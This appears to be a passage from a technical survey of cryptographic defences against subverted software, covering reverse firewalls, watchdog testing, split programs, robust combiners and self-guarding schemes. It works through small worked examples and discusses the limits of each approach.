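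A large quantum computer could break Diffie–Hellman. The usual replacements are key encapsulation mechanisms, in which one side sends a random key encrypted under the other's public key. In *Subversion-resilient Key-exchange in the Post-quantum World*, Duverger, Fouque and colleagues (2026) had to define a new kind that a firewall can re-randomise, and they built one from Kyber, a quantum-resistant scheme based on lattices. They also settled for a firewall that restores a particular property the subversion destroyed, such as the secrecy of the agreed key, rather than one that stops every leak.

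Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Composable Subversion-Resilient Authenticated Key Exchange*, present a framework that covers programs that misbehave on a secret trigger input and prevents either side from controlling the key. Its proofs also hold when the protocol runs alongside arbitrary other protocols. The firewalls are transparent, so a company can install one without telling the people its staff communicate with.

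### What a firewall cannot remove

A firewall depends on its own random numbers. In the ElGamal example, an eavesdropper who knew the firewall had used the exponent 4 could divide (2, 3) by 4⁴ and 18⁴ and recover the original (16, 18), with any hidden signal intact. A firewall with a faulty or subverted random number generator may therefore give Alice no protection. *Subversion-Resilient Authenticated Encryption without Random Oracles* (Bemmann, Berndt and colleagues, 2023) points out that the model assumes the firewall itself runs honest code. Stacking firewalls from different suppliers reduces this risk, since one good source of randomness is enough.

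The scheme must also have the right algebraic structure. ElGamal ciphertexts can be re-randomised because multiplying them adds their exponents. Ordinary symmetric ciphers lack this structure, and schemes that provide authenticity are designed so that the receiver notices if an outsider changes a message. Bemmann and colleagues cite this as a general weakness of reverse firewalls. They developed a defence that uses a watchdog to test the program before use. Their scheme protects both encryption and decryption.

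The same conflict makes chosen-ciphertext security hard to reach. In the standard test for it, an attacker receives a ciphertext and must work out what it contains, but may ask for the decryption of any other ciphertext. If the scheme allows re-randomisation, the attacker can re-randomise the ciphertext and ask for the result to be decrypted, which reveals the message. A scheme that a firewall can re-randomise therefore always fails this test. Dodis and colleagues used a slightly weaker test, in which the attacker cannot obtain the decryption of any ciphertext that contains the original message. Some schemes pass the weaker test and allow re-randomisation, but they are relatively slow, and re-randomisation works only on valid ciphertexts. To protect against arbitrary programs, a firewall would also need to re-randomise invalid ones. Dodis and colleagues left open whether this is possible,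 and Bemmann and colleagues wrote in 2023 that no candidate was yet known. The four-message protocol avoids this problem, but it needs a group with a bilinear map and a stronger mathematical assumption than ordinary Diffie–Hellman.

Re-randomisation doesn't hide when a message was sent. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz leave timing out of their definitions, as the 2014 definitions did, but recommend that a real firewall fix the time between receiving a message from the network and forwarding Alice's reply. The firewall may also need to control the timing of incoming messages and, with more than two parties, would have to consider the order in which they arrive. A firewall can do this, whereas a scheme with unique ciphertexts leaves timing to the suspect program.

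A firewall also cannot block a leak through a value that the protocol is meant to reveal. In a commitment scheme, for example, a firewall can re-randomise the commitment so that nothing leaks before it is opened. But when Alice's program opens it, the receiver learns the committed value, and a subverted program could have put her key there. A firewall that prevented this would also prevent honest senders from revealing their values. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz therefore conclude that no firewall for a commitment scheme can strongly resist exfiltration from the sender to the receiver.

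Dodis and colleagues likewise observe that a reverse firewall for messaging cannot correct a message that was changed before encryption. If Alice writes 9 and her program encrypts 13, the firewall turns the ciphertext into a fresh encryption of 13, and Bob reads 13. Re-randomisation preserves the content by design, and the firewall has no access to what Alice meant to write. Anyone who filters the output of an AI model faces the same difficulty, because the text is the content.

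The impossibility applies only to leaks to the intended receiver, and only when the program may send anything. Alice's secret is still safe from eavesdroppers if Bob is honest. If the program must deliver the message Alice wrote, a firewall can ensure that Bob receives that message and nothing else, and all of the firewalls that Dodis and colleagues built for messaging do so. To catch a program that swaps the message, somebody has to compare what Alice wrote with what her machine sent, and a firewall that holds no secrets can read only what her machine sent.

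## Watchdogs and programs split into parts

A watchdog tests a program against its specification, whereas a reverse firewall handles only the messages that enter and leave Alice's machine. *Cliptography*, which Russell and colleagues first posted in July 2015 and published the following year, builds a general defence on such tests. The paper lets the subverter write every algorithm in a scheme, including key generation, which the theorems about unique ciphertexts assume to be honest.

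### Detected or harmless

Russell and colleagues describe three participants in the model. The subverter supplies an implementation of every algorithm. The watchdog has the specification and runs each implementation on inputs of its choice, without reading the code. The user then uses the same implementations while the subverter tries to break the scheme. In public-key encryption, for example, the user generates a key pair with the subverter's program and encrypts one of two messages, and the subverter has to guess which.

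A design is secure if there is a single watchdog such that, for every subverter with feasible computing time, either the watchdog can tell the implementation from the specification or the subverter's advantage is negligible. A design can therefore be secure even if a subverter could write a program that leaks everything, as long as the watchdog's tests would expose that program.

The subverter's advantage must be negligible, meaning that as keys get longer, it shrinks faster than one over any fixed power of the key length. The watchdog's chance of noticing only has to be non-negligible. For an n-bit key, a 1/n³ chance of noticing is enough, which is about one in two million when n is 128.

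Watchdogs differ in what they can observe. An offline watchdog tests the program once, before use. An online watchdog also reads everything the users send each other. An omniscient watchdog has the users' secret keys as well. Bemmann, Chen and Jager, in *Subversion-Resilient Public Key Encryption with Practical Watchdogs* (2021), point out that the proofs for unique ciphertexts implicitly need an omniscient watchdog, because checking that a ciphertext decrypts correctly takes the decryption key. An online watchdog is enough for unique signatures, since anyone can check a signature.

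Watchdogs also differ in whether they must handle every subverter or only one. A universal watchdog must handle all of them, and it is fixed before the subverter writes any code. A fitted watchdog is designed for one particular subverter, and it may know how the attack works but not the random subversion key. Fitted watchdogs are less useful in practice, because users would have to run a different one for each possible subverter. A security proof is therefore strongest with a universal offline watchdog, and most of the later work aims for that.

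### What a test can establish

Suppose that a component is deterministic and that the watchdog knows how its inputs will be distributed in use. The watchdog can draw inputs from the same distribution and compare each output with the specification. If the component is wrong on a fraction p of inputs, the probability that n tests all pass is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.03% and n = 10,000, this is about 5%. If all 10,000 of the watchdog's random tests pass, the faulty fraction is therefore below about 0.03%, or one input in 3,300, with 95% confidence. This bound applies to inputs drawn at random, so it gives no assurance about an input that the subverter picks, such as a secret trigger.

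A component that generates random strings has no single correct output, but the watchdog can run it many times and check whether any outputs match. If the subverter could guess the output one time in 1,000, two runs would match at least one time in a million, while two honest 128-bit strings would almost never match. The watchdog can therefore catch strings that the subverter can predict, but not a bias that only the holder of the subversion key can recognise.

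Even this requires the component to have no memory. A generator with a counter could output F(1), F(2), F(3), ..., where F is a pseudorandom function keyed with the subversion key. The strings would never repeat, yet the subverter could compute them all. The proofs therefore assume that subverted components keep no state between runs, or at least that the watchdog can reset them.

### Hashing the generator's output

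Key generation has to be random, so a subverter can hide information in the key. Russell and colleagues give an example with a one-way permutation, which scrambles strings and is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The specification describes each permutation by a random index and some random padding. The subverted generator chooses an index for which it has a trapdoor, information that makes reversing easy. It then encrypts the trapdoor under the subversion key and puts the result in the padding. The subverter can decrypt the padding and reverse the permutation, but the description looks random to everyone else.

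Cryptographers have long used "nothing up my sleeve" numbers to address a similar worry about the constants in their designs. The cipher Blowfish, for instance, takes constants from the digits of π, which its designer could not have chosen to suit a backdoor. Russell and colleagues get a comparable effect by hashing the key generator's output and using the hash.

This works because a given subversion key lets its holder break only a small fraction of the keys that an honest generator might produce. If it worked on many of them, an ordinary attacker could make up a subversion key, follow the subverter's method and break the honest scheme. Hashing turns the subverted generator's output into an unpredictable key, which is almost certainly outside that small fraction.

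The proof treats the specified hash function as a random oracle, an idealised function that gives a random answer to each new input and the same answer when an input repeats. The subverter may still tamper with the program that computes the hash. But hashing is deterministic, and its inputs come from the key generator, which the watchdog can run. Random tests therefore limit how often the program can be wrong.

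Many keys have a mathematical structure that hashing would destroy. The specification therefore splits key generation into a part that only draws a random string and a deterministic part that turns the string into a key. The program hashes the string before passing it to the second part. Russell and colleagues call a specification divided this way a split program. The subverter has to supply each part separately, since the watchdog would reject anything else.

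The same idea can repair a generator like Dual EC. Earlier work had shown that no public function applied to a generator's output can remove a backdoor in general, so Russell and colleagues hash the generator's public parameters instead. They also built a signature scheme in which the subverter may write all the algorithms, but the scheme needs an online watchdog.

Hashing does not remove every leak. Russell, Tang and colleagues demonstrated this in *Generic Semantic Security against a Kleptographic Adversary* (2017) with an attack on the encryption of a single bit. The subverted generator draws a random string, hashes it just as the rest of the program will, and computes the ciphertexts that would result for 0 and 1. It repeats this with new strings until F gives 0 for the encryption of 0 and 1 for the encryption of 1, which takes four attempts on average. The subverter can then learn which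 bit Alice encrypted by computing F on her ciphertext.

This is the biased-ciphertext attack moved into the random number generator. It works even with a perfect, untampered hash function, because the generator can compute the hash in advance. A watchdog that collected a trillion 128-bit strings would have a detection advantage of at most about 2^−44, plus a small term for F. A slight bias is tolerable when the only aim is to prevent others from reversing a permutation or forging a signature, but encryption has to hide every bit.

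### Two isolated generators

The attack fails if the generator cannot compute the hash in advance. Russell and colleagues therefore use two generators, run them in isolation from each other, and hash their outputs together:

r = H(r₀ ‖ r₁).

The first generator chooses r₀ without access to r₁, so it cannot check whether r will suit the subverter. The same applies to the second generator, which lacks r₀. This holds even if both contain the same subversion key, so the user can run one program twice.

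r can depend on the subversion key only if subverted code has already hashed this exact pair of strings. The subverter could have tried pairs while writing the code, and each generator could try pairs while running, but they have time for only a limited number. The watchdog's test for repeats ensures that neither string is predictable, so the chance that one of those pairs comes up is negligible, and r looks random even to the subverter.

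Once the randomness is clean, the rest of the encryption program is deterministic and the watchdog can test it. For a one-bit message, it tests the program on both 0 and 1, with keys and random strings generated the same way as in actual use. The method works for any secure encryption scheme and, unlike a reverse firewall, doesn't require algebraic structure or trusted random numbers.

Alice could encrypt a longer message one bit at a time, but a 1,000-bit message would then need 1,000 ciphertexts. If she encrypts it in one piece, there are too many possible messages to test, and the subverter can make one of them a trigger.

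### Masking the message

Russell and colleagues block the trigger by never giving the suspect program a message that the subverter could have chosen. Alice's machine uses a pair of isolated generators to produce a random string u, called a mask. It adds u to the message m by exclusive or (XOR), which flips each bit of m where u has a 1. For example, the mask 0110 turns the message 1011 into 1101. The encryption program receives only this masked message, and Alice's machine sends the ciphertext together with u. Bob's program decrypts the ciphertext, and his machine adds u again to recover m. An eavesdropper can read u but learns nothing about m from it, because the masked message is encrypted.

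If u is uniformly random, so is the masked message, whatever m is. A subverter who gets Alice to send the trigger therefore gains nothing, because the encryption program receives the masked trigger. For a 128-bit trigger, the probability that the masked message equals the trigger is 2^−128.

Masking also makes the watchdog's tests relevant to every message. Alice's message reaches the program as a random input, so the chance that the program handles it wrongly equals the fraction of inputs it handles wrongly. After 10,000 successful tests on random inputs, the watchdog can put that fraction below about 0.03%. Without masking, those tests would not limit the chance that the program mishandles the message Alice sends next. The idea comes from the theory of self-correcting programs, which shows how to turn a program that is right on most inputs into one that is very likely to be right on any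 given input.

A chance of 0.03% is still large for cryptography, since a single fault can leak the key. At that rate, a program that encrypts 1,000 messages would have about a 26% chance of going wrong at least once. A more cautious subverter might make the program fail on one input in a million. The program would then pass 10,000 tests 99% of the time, but have about a 63% chance of leaking over a million messages. Masking defeats very rare triggers and testing exposes common faults, but faults at rates between the two take a great deal of testing to find.

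The user must be able to trust the addition, because if the subverter supplied the code for it, that code could leave the trigger unmasked. The encryption program must also have no access to u, or it could undo the mask and check for the trigger.

Masking also protects Bob. A subverter might want to censor a particular message by making Bob's program decrypt it wrongly, but the program produces only a masked version, which cannot be used to identify the message. A subverter who sends Bob a specially made ciphertext is harder to stop because that input is not random. The 2017 scheme keeps messages secret from someone who can have messages encrypted, but it does not cover attackers who submit their own ciphertexts, as in Armour and Poettering's active attack.

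### Hash functions and signatures

A subverted hash function poses the same problem as a subverted encryption program if the subverter can choose its input. *Let a Non-barking Watchdog Bite* (Chow, Russell and colleagues, 2019) recounts how the four researchers behind the watchdog model found a way to correct such a function in 2018. If the subverted program disagrees with a random oracle on only a negligible fraction of inputs, their construction turns it into a function that is as good as an ideal one. The construction needs public random numbers drawn after the subverter has delivered the code. According to Bemmann and colleagues, it also uses a trusted XOR, and later work fixed an error in the original proof.

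Signatures seemed to require an online watchdog, because a signing program can contain a secret trigger. *Subversion-Resilient Signatures without Random Oracles* (Bemmann, Berndt and Chen, 2023) reports that Russell and colleagues had found that an offline watchdog was not enough in their original framework, even if the subverter replaced only the signing program. Chow and colleagues designed two schemes that get around this by splitting the program into smaller parts.

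One of them adds masking to any existing signature scheme. Chow and colleagues sign the mask u and the masked message u ⊕ m separately, where ⊕ is XOR, and publish both signatures with u. They mark the two halves with different symbols, so that one cannot stand in for the other, and include a fresh random tag in both, so that nobody can combine halves from different signatures. Without these protections, anyone could forge a signature after Alice had signed two messages. Her signatures on the first mask, a, and the second mask, c, would together form a valid signature on the message a ⊕ c, which she never signed. The user still has to trust the program that checks signatures.

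Their other scheme allows the subverter to write that program too. It is based on the full-domain hash, in which the signer hashes the message and uses a trapdoor to reverse a one-way permutation on the result. Even if the hash function is corrected, the subverter could choose a message in advance, compute its corrected hash, and write a reversing program that outputs the secret key on that value. The scheme therefore makes the hash depend on public random numbers drawn after the code is complete, so the subverter cannot compute the value in advance.

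A signature-checking program normally outputs accept or reject, so a subverted one could accept a forgery prepared in advance. In this scheme, the suspect program only applies the permutation to the signature, and the user's machine compares the result with the hash of the message in a trusted step. To get a forgery accepted, the program would have to output that hash, which looks random and which the subverter could not have predicted when writing the code. The subverter might try to put the hash inside the forged signature, along with a signal that triggers the program to copy it out. A limit on the signature's length prevents this by leaving too little room for both.

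### Shorter tests

Asymptotic definitions limit how fast a watchdog's running time can grow with the key length, but not how long a test takes for a given key. Bemmann and colleagues objected in 2021 that a watchdog might have to run longer than the subverter. Their example is a program that goes wrong for one random string in P², where P is the number of tests. If P is a million, the program fails on one string in a trillion, and a million tests would catch it only about one time in a million. The definition still counts this as detection. Russell and colleagues had noted that repetition can raise a small detection probability ε to 1 − δ, but this takes about (1/ε) × log(1/δ) repetitions.

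Bemmann and colleagues use several copies of the program instead of testing one copy for longer. In their scheme, Alice uses a key encapsulation mechanism to send Bob a random symmetric key. Her machine runs the suspect mechanism n times, with a separate public key each time, and combines the n symmetric keys with a trusted XOR. If at least one run follows the specification, the subverter cannot predict that run's key and so cannot predict the combined key.

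The subverter now has to choose how often the program should go wrong. If it goes wrong often, the watchdog will notice. If it goes wrong rarely, at least one of the n runs will almost certainly be honest. With N tests, the best faulty fraction for the subverter is n/(N + n), and the chance of passing every test and then corrupting all n runs is

(N/(N + n))^N × (n/(N + n))^n.

With n = 8 runs and N = 2^18 tests (about 262,000), the subverter does best by making the program fail on about one input in 33,000. Such a program has about a 0.03% chance of passing all the tests, and the chance that all eight runs go wrong is about 2^−120, so the chance of both is about 2^−131. With 32 runs, 256 tests are enough to get this below 2^−128. With four runs it takes 2^33 tests, which Bemmann and colleagues expect a laptop to finish in a few hours at most. Using more runs reduces the number of tests needed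 but makes keys and ciphertexts longer.

Alice's machine uses another trusted XOR to encrypt the message with the combined key. No suspect component receives the message, so the message cannot act as a trigger. However, the message can be no longer than the key.

The scheme also has a simpler source of randomness, based on a trick of John von Neumann's. The machine runs a suspect generator twice to get two bits. If they are 1 then 0, it outputs 1; if they are 0 then 1, it outputs 0; and if they are equal, it discards them and tries again. Suppose the generator produces a 1 with probability p. Then each order has probability p(1 − p), so the output is perfectly random however biased the generator is. The watchdog needs to check only the small function that compares the bits, which has four possible inputs. Each bit of output takes four bits on average from a fair generator, and just over five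 from one that produces a 1 only a quarter of the time. A generator that always produces the same bit would make the program run forever, which users would notice.

### Doing without idealised hash functions

No real hash function is a random oracle, so cryptographers prefer proofs that do not need one. The authenticated encryption scheme that Bemmann and colleagues published in 2023 has such a proof. Decryption is the hard part to protect because the attacker can send Bob's program any ciphertext.

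The construction starts from a weak pseudorandom function, which only has to look random on randomly chosen inputs. Since the watchdog can draw random inputs too, any implementation that passes the watchdog's tests is good enough for such inputs. The remaining problem is to apply the function to a message the attacker has chosen.

A 1990s construction by Moni Naor and Omer Reingold solves this problem by using the message only to select keys. Each bit of the message has two random keys, one for 0 and one for 1. For the message 0110, a trusted step picks the 0 key from the first and fourth pairs and the 1 key from the second and third. The suspect function F then combines the first two selected keys into one value, the last two into another, and those two values into the result. F receives only random keys and its own random-looking outputs, so the attacker cannot feed it a trigger. A 128-bit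 message needs 256 keys and 127 applications of F.

The result serves as the message's authentication tag. Bob's machine has to check the tag with a trusted comparison, since a subverted one could accept a particular forgery. To encrypt, Alice's machine uses the function to produce a stream of random-looking bits and combines them with the message using a trusted XOR. Bemmann and colleagues assume that key generation is honest, because two people who share a key usually have to agree on it through a separate protocol, which a subverter could attack in other ways.

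For signatures, Bemmann and colleagues rely on the subverter having to deliver the code before anyone draws the random value that a forger must reverse. A one-way permutation spreads random inputs evenly over all possible outputs, so a planted trigger is very unlikely to produce that value. From this they build Leslie Lamport's one-time signatures, in which the signer reveals one of two secret values for each bit of the message. A trusted comparison checks each revealed value against a published one.

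To sign more than one message, the scheme also needs a hash function that shortens its input, and the subverter can attack this function too. Suppose the function turns 256 bits into 128. The subverter can pick a secret 128-bit string k and write a program that, on any input beginning with k, outputs the other half of the input. The subverter can then produce any hash value, while a random test input has only a 2^−128 chance of beginning with k. Bemmann and colleagues avoid this by using functions that remove only one bit at a time and by masking the input with a random string drawn after the code is complete. Going from 256 bits to 128 takes 128 such functions, and the watchdog has to test each one. The researchers acknowledge that the signatures are larger and slower than those of earlier schemes.

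### What the user still trusts

All of these constructions need an honest watchdog and an honest step that passes data between the parts and combines the results. The table lists what else each one needs.

| Construction | Watchdog | Other trusted steps or inputs | Random oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way permutations and key generation, 2016 | Offline | None | Yes |
| Signatures, 2016 | Online | None | Yes |
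| Public-key encryption, 2017 | Offline | XOR for long messages | Yes |
| Corrected hash function, 2018 | Offline | XOR; public random numbers drawn after delivery | Yes |
| Masked version of any signature scheme, 2019 | Offline | XOR; the program that checks signatures | No |
| Full-domain-hash signatures, 2019 | Offline | XOR and comparison; public random numbers drawn after delivery | Yes |
| Public-key encryption with short tests, 2021 | Offline | XOR | No |
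| Authenticated encryption, 2023 | Offline | XOR and comparison; key generation | No |
| Signatures from one-way permutations, 2023 | Offline | XOR and comparison | No |

The proofs no longer apply if the two generators can exchange even a little information, or if the encryption program can find the mask in memory, so it is fair to ask whether the parts can be isolated in practice. Russell and colleagues reply that programmers already divide software into modules and that tools for isolating them exist. They mention Docker, which runs programs in separate containers, AppArmor, which limits a program's access to operating system resources, and Intel's SGX, which uses hardware to protect areas of memory. A user could also run one generator on another computer.

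They add that every other defence also assumes isolation, usually implicitly. A reverse firewall, for example, is useless if the subverted machine can reprogram it. This is true, but a firewall needs only one boundary, between two devices. A split program needs boundaries between several suspect parts that may run on the same machine and handle every message. The user also has to trust whoever supplied the isolation tool.

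The trusted steps are open to a similar objection, since a defence against untrusted software should not depend on trusted software. Bemmann and colleagues answer that triggers make some trusted operation unavoidable, and that an XOR or a comparison is simple enough to build in trustworthy hardware. These operations contain no cryptography, so an engineer can check them far more easily than an encryption library. In some later schemes, the step that assembles the parts is more complex. In the 2023 authenticated encryption scheme, for example, it has to select the right keys and pass values up a tree.

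None of the offline watchdogs can catch a time bomb, a program that behaves correctly until some later moment. A component with a counter could follow the specification for its first billion runs and leak the key on the next. Bemmann and colleagues exclude such programs from their model and note that reverse firewalls can deal with them. They must also assume that components meant to be deterministic really are. A component that could make random choices could misbehave so rarely that the watchdog would probably miss it, and the same inputs would pass if tested again. Bemmann and colleagues do not claim that watchdogs are better than other defences, since each defence rests on different assumptions.

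### Robust combiners

Before the recent work on watchdogs, cryptographers had robust combiners for using components they do not fully trust. A combiner joins several versions of the same tool, and the result is secure if at least one version is, even if nobody knows which. For example, Alice might get key encapsulation programs from three suppliers and combine their keys by XOR. If one supplier is honest and its program keeps its key secret from the others, the combined key is secret too.

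The 2021 scheme by Bemmann and colleagues also combines keys by XOR, but it runs one supplier's program several times. The watchdog's tests make it very likely that at least one run follows the specification. Bemmann and colleagues explain that combiners were designed for cases where users don't know which scheme is secure, for instance because the schemes rest on different mathematical assumptions. A combiner needs no tests, but it fails if the same subverter has reached all the suppliers. A user who can find suppliers unlikely to collude may therefore prefer a combiner, while a user with only one supplier needs a watchdog.

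A combiner does not automatically protect against triggers. If several public-key encryption programs each receive the message, any one of them could send it unencrypted when it matches a secret trigger, even if the others have not been subverted. Bemmann and colleagues therefore combine only keys and add the message afterwards.

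## Self-guarding schemes

A watchdog can test the program on Alice's phone today, but a software update may replace that program next week. In *Self-Guarding Cryptographic Protocols against Algorithm Substitution Attacks*, Fischlin and Mazaheri (2018) proposed a defence that starts before the update. While the program still follows its specification, Alice's phone stores some of its outputs, called samples. If a subverter later replaces the program, the phone combines the samples with the new program's outputs so that nothing leaks. A scheme that does this is called self-guarding. It needs no device on the network, and it works even if nobody notices the substitution.

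Mazaheri (2020) gives a fuller account of the work in *Cryptographic Primitives that Resist Backdooring and Subversion*, explaining that the two researchers didn't want to depend on detection, because users may never find an attack that a test could in theory expose. The Heartbleed flaw, for example, went unnoticed for more than two years after it entered the open-source library OpenSSL in 2011. It may have been an accident, but someone could have introduced a deliberate flaw in the same way.

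### An honest beginning

The security definition is a game with three steps:

1. A referee uses the genuine program to generate keys and collect samples.
2. The subverter receives any public key and delivers a replacement program.
3. The subverter attacks the self-guarding scheme in the usual way. For encryption, this means choosing two messages and guessing which of them the scheme encrypted. The scheme has the samples and runs either the genuine program or the replacement.

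The scheme is self-guarding if the replacement improves the subverter's chance of winning by at most a negligible amount. The definition doesn't require Alice's messages to get through, so the scheme may stop with an error. The subverter can tailor the replacement to Alice's public key but can't rewrite it during the attack, unlike malware in the model that Ateniese, Magri and Venturi used for signatures.

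Alice's phone could satisfy this definition by keeping a copy of the honest program and ignoring the replacement. Fischlin and Mazaheri rule this out because they want the trusted part to be as small as possible. Apart from calling the suspect program, a self-guarding scheme may perform only operations that are easy to implement and hard to subvert.

Mazaheri compares self-guarding to public key pinning, in which a browser stores the certificate it receives on its first visit to a website and rejects a different one later. Both methods rely on the first encounter being trustworthy and use it to limit what an attacker can do afterwards.

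### Masking a message with a stored ciphertext

The public-key construction works with any homomorphic encryption scheme, meaning one in which combining two ciphertexts combines the messages inside them. ElGamal is one such scheme. In the small example used for reverse firewalls, arithmetic is modulo 23, the generator is 4, Bob's secret key is 3 and his public key is 18.

During the honest phase, Alice's phone draws a random message, say 12, and has the program encrypt it. With the random exponent 7, the ciphertext is (8, 3). The phone stores 12 and (8, 3) as one sample.

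Later, a subverter replaces the program, and Alice wants to send the message 9. Her phone multiplies 9 by the stored 12 to get 108, which leaves 16, and asks the suspect program to encrypt 16. Suppose the program uses the exponent 2 and returns (16, 9). The phone divides this by the stored ciphertext, one number at a time. Since 16/8 = 2 and 9/3 = 3, it sends (2, 3), which Bob's unmodified program decrypts to 9.

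The suspect program received only the number 16. The mask was equally likely to be any of the group's eleven elements, so 16 could have come from any possible message, and a secret trigger in Alice's message never reaches the program. Mazaheri credits this step to the masking that Russell and colleagues introduced in 2017. In their scheme, Alice sends the mask with the ciphertext and Bob has to remove it, whereas here the division removes it before the message leaves Alice's phone.

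The division also prevents the program from controlling the final randomness. Dividing ElGamal ciphertexts subtracts their exponents, so the ciphertext (2, 3) has the exponent 2 − 7, which is 6 modulo 11. The program chose the 2, but the 7 was random and came from the honest phase, so the result is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 10, whatever exponent the program picks.

The program might instead return a string that isn't a ciphertext and use it to signal the number 16 to the subverter. The subverter would still need the mask to recover Alice's message. The mask appears on the network only in its honest encryption, (8, 3), so the subverter would have to break ElGamal encryption to find it. The phone therefore doesn't have to check whether the program's output is well formed, unlike a reverse firewall. If the output is malformed, Bob can't read the message, but an eavesdropper can't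 read it either.

This protection takes little computation. Mazaheri counts two multiplications and an inversion for removing the mask, and no exponentiation, which is the slow part of ElGamal encryption. The main drawback is storage, because every message uses up a sample. If Alice's phone used the mask 12 again for the message 3, the program would receive 13. A program with a memory could then divide 16 by 13 to get 3, the ratio of her two messages, and leak it.

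With a 2,048-bit prime, a sample is three numbers of 256 bytes each. A million samples take up 768 megabytes and protect a million messages of at most 256 bytes each. When the samples run out, the scheme stops encrypting. The phone could extend its supply by re-randomising old samples, but Mazaheri advises against this because it would be almost the same as writing a trusted encryption program.

### Symmetric encryption and signatures

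The construction for symmetric encryption masks the program's output rather than the message, because the suspect program has Alice's key and can leak it even if the message is masked. A sample is again a random message with its honest encryption. When Alice sends a message, the program encrypts it, and her phone pads the result to a fixed length and XORs it with the random message. The phone sends this masked ciphertext together with the honest encryption of the random message. Bob's machine decrypts the random message, uses it to unmask the ciphertext, and decrypts the result.

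A subverter watching the network sees the program's output only under a mask the program didn't have. This stops the biased-ciphertext attack, even if the program keeps state. It works with any ordinary secure cipher, whereas a reverse firewall needs ciphertexts it can re-randomise. But Bob's software has to change and decrypt twice per message. The mask must also be longer than the ciphertext it hides. For a 1,000-byte message and a cipher that adds 16 bytes, Alice's phone stores and sends about 2,050 bytes. Her phone could stretch a short mask with a pseudorandom function, but she would then have to trust that function's code too.

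The program receives the real message in this construction, so it might leak information about it by refusing to encrypt or by returning a string that is too long. The security model seems to exclude such signals because it requires a replacement to return the same kind of output as the original, but a real subverter might not respect that limit.

The signature construction has no limit on the number of signatures, but it works only if the subverted program has no memory. Alice's phone creates, say, 128 independent key pairs for a deterministic signature scheme. For each pair, it stores a random message and its honest signature. To sign a new message, it XORs the message and the stored signature with the random message. It then gives the program both the result and the stored random message to sign under each key, in random order.

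Both strings look random to the program, but the phone already has the correct signature for one of them. If the program signs either string incorrectly, the phone has at least a 50% chance of detecting it, after which the phone never signs again. A program that signs incorrectly at least once under each of the 128 keys goes undetected with a probability of at most 2^−128. At least one key therefore almost certainly has only correct signatures, and a forger would need valid signatures under every key. A program with a memory would defeat the test by recognising the stored message, which comes back every time Alice signs.

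Each signature takes 256 calls to the program. If the program's own signatures are 64 bytes and messages are hashed to 32 bytes, the final signature is about 28 kilobytes. A user who can reliably check signatures has a much more efficient option, which is to use a scheme with unique signatures and check each one before sending it. Mazaheri's construction is for users who can store a few signatures safely but can't run a trusted checking program. Recipients still have to check the signatures with honest software.

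### A device swapped in the post

Fischlin and Mazaheri also applied the idea to physical uncloneable functions, or PUFs. A PUF is a device that nobody can copy and that gives an unpredictable response to each challenge. Alice can measure its response to a random challenge and post the device to Bob. Once he confirms it has arrived, she sends him the challenge, and both derive a key from the response. Anyone who handled the device in transit could not have known which challenge to try.

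A watchdog could do little here, because a PUF has no specification to compare it with. Bob can test the device on a second challenge whose response Alice has measured, but this isn't enough. Mazaheri describes a replacement device that contains the original and answers each challenge with either the true response or a string of zeros, with equal probability. With probability 1/4, it passes the test and then makes Bob's key all zeros.

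In the self-guarding protocol, Alice and Bob hash the same response in three ways. Two of the hashes are tags that let each side check that the other has the same response, and the third is the key. Since the tags depend on the whole response, a swapped device can't pass the check and then change the key. Each key uses up one measurement taken before the device left Alice's hands.

### Making the program prove its work

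Both encryption schemes and the key exchange run out of samples. To collect more, the user again needs an honest program or device, which may no longer be available. *Self-Guarding Arbitrary Cryptographic Primitives and 2PC Protocols* (Friolo, Reale and Venturi, 2026) removed this limit using verifiable computation.

Verifiable computation comes from a different problem, in which a client with little computing power pays a more powerful worker to do its calculations and wants to be sure that the answers are right. *Non-Interactive Verifiable Computing* explains that checking a result must take substantially less effort than computing it from scratch. The worker therefore returns a short proof with each answer. *Improved Delegation of Computation using Fully Homomorphic Encryption* requires that no worker can feasibly get the client to accept anything other than the correct result F(x), even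 though the client keeps choosing new inputs x.

Rosario Gennaro, Craig Gentry and Bryan Parno met this requirement with Yao's garbled circuits. The client garbles a circuit for F once and gives it to the worker. A worker who evaluates the circuit correctly obtains the tag for the right bit on each output wire, and claiming the wrong bit would mean guessing the other tag. Fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with data it can't read, makes it safe to reuse the garbled circuit for many inputs. The preparation takes time proportional to the size of the circuit, but the time to check an answer depends only on the output length and the security level.

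Like a self-guarding scheme, this arrangement has an honest setup followed by many runs of an untrusted program, a similarity Mazaheri noted in 2020. The main difference was that self-guarding schemes were meant to restore secrecy and didn't necessarily produce correct results.

Friolo and colleagues propose a universal "self-guarder", which works for any cryptographic primitive and supports an unlimited number of runs. After one trusted setup, it wraps the user's program so that a subverted version can't leak the user's data, and it preserves the correctness of the genuine program. A compiler adds what the program needs to prove that it computed correctly. The self-guarder also covers any two-party protocol in the stand-alone setting, where the security proof considers the protocol on its own.

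A proof of correctness stops ASAs only if it covers the program's random choices. In the biased-ciphertext attack, the honest program could have sent any of the ciphertexts, so proving that a ciphertext is valid wouldn't stop the attack. The program has to prove that it used particular random values that it didn't choose. The proof can also become a hidden channel if the program can choose among several valid proofs and the subverter can see them. A checker for such proofs is much more complicated than an XOR, so removing the limit on use adds to the code that the user has to trust.

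### Trusting the past

Self-guarding doesn't protect a user whose program was subverted from the start. An intruder altered Juniper's router software in 2012. A company that bought a router in 2010 could have collected samples for two years before the change, but one that bought a router with the altered software in 2013 had no such period. A reverse firewall can protect both companies because it doesn't depend on the machine's history, but it has to handle every message for as long as the machine is in use, and it needs good random numbers of its own.

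In Mazaheri's comparison, self-guarding is easier than firewalls to apply to symmetric encryption and hardware tokens, while firewalls perform better for most other purposes. Storing samples creates a risk, because a subverted program that can read them can undo the masks. Mazaheri argues that stealing samples would require targeted attacks, since every user has different ones, and that such attacks are much harder to carry out on a large scale than distributing a bad update.

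Self-guarding assumes that the first version of the program is honest, and a watchdog can provide evidence that it is. The two methods work well together because the watchdog can test the program on the day Alice installs it, and the samples then protect her after later updates that nobody has tested.

Time bombs are harder to defend against. In the definition, the subverter delivers the replacement after the phone has collected its samples, so the replacement has no record of them. A time bomb on the phone from the start could produce honest samples and record every mask. Once active, it could unmask Alice's messages and cancel out the stored randomness. The honest phase must therefore be free of hidden record-keeping as well as wrong outputs, but an offline watchdog that compares outputs with a specification can confirm only the outputs.

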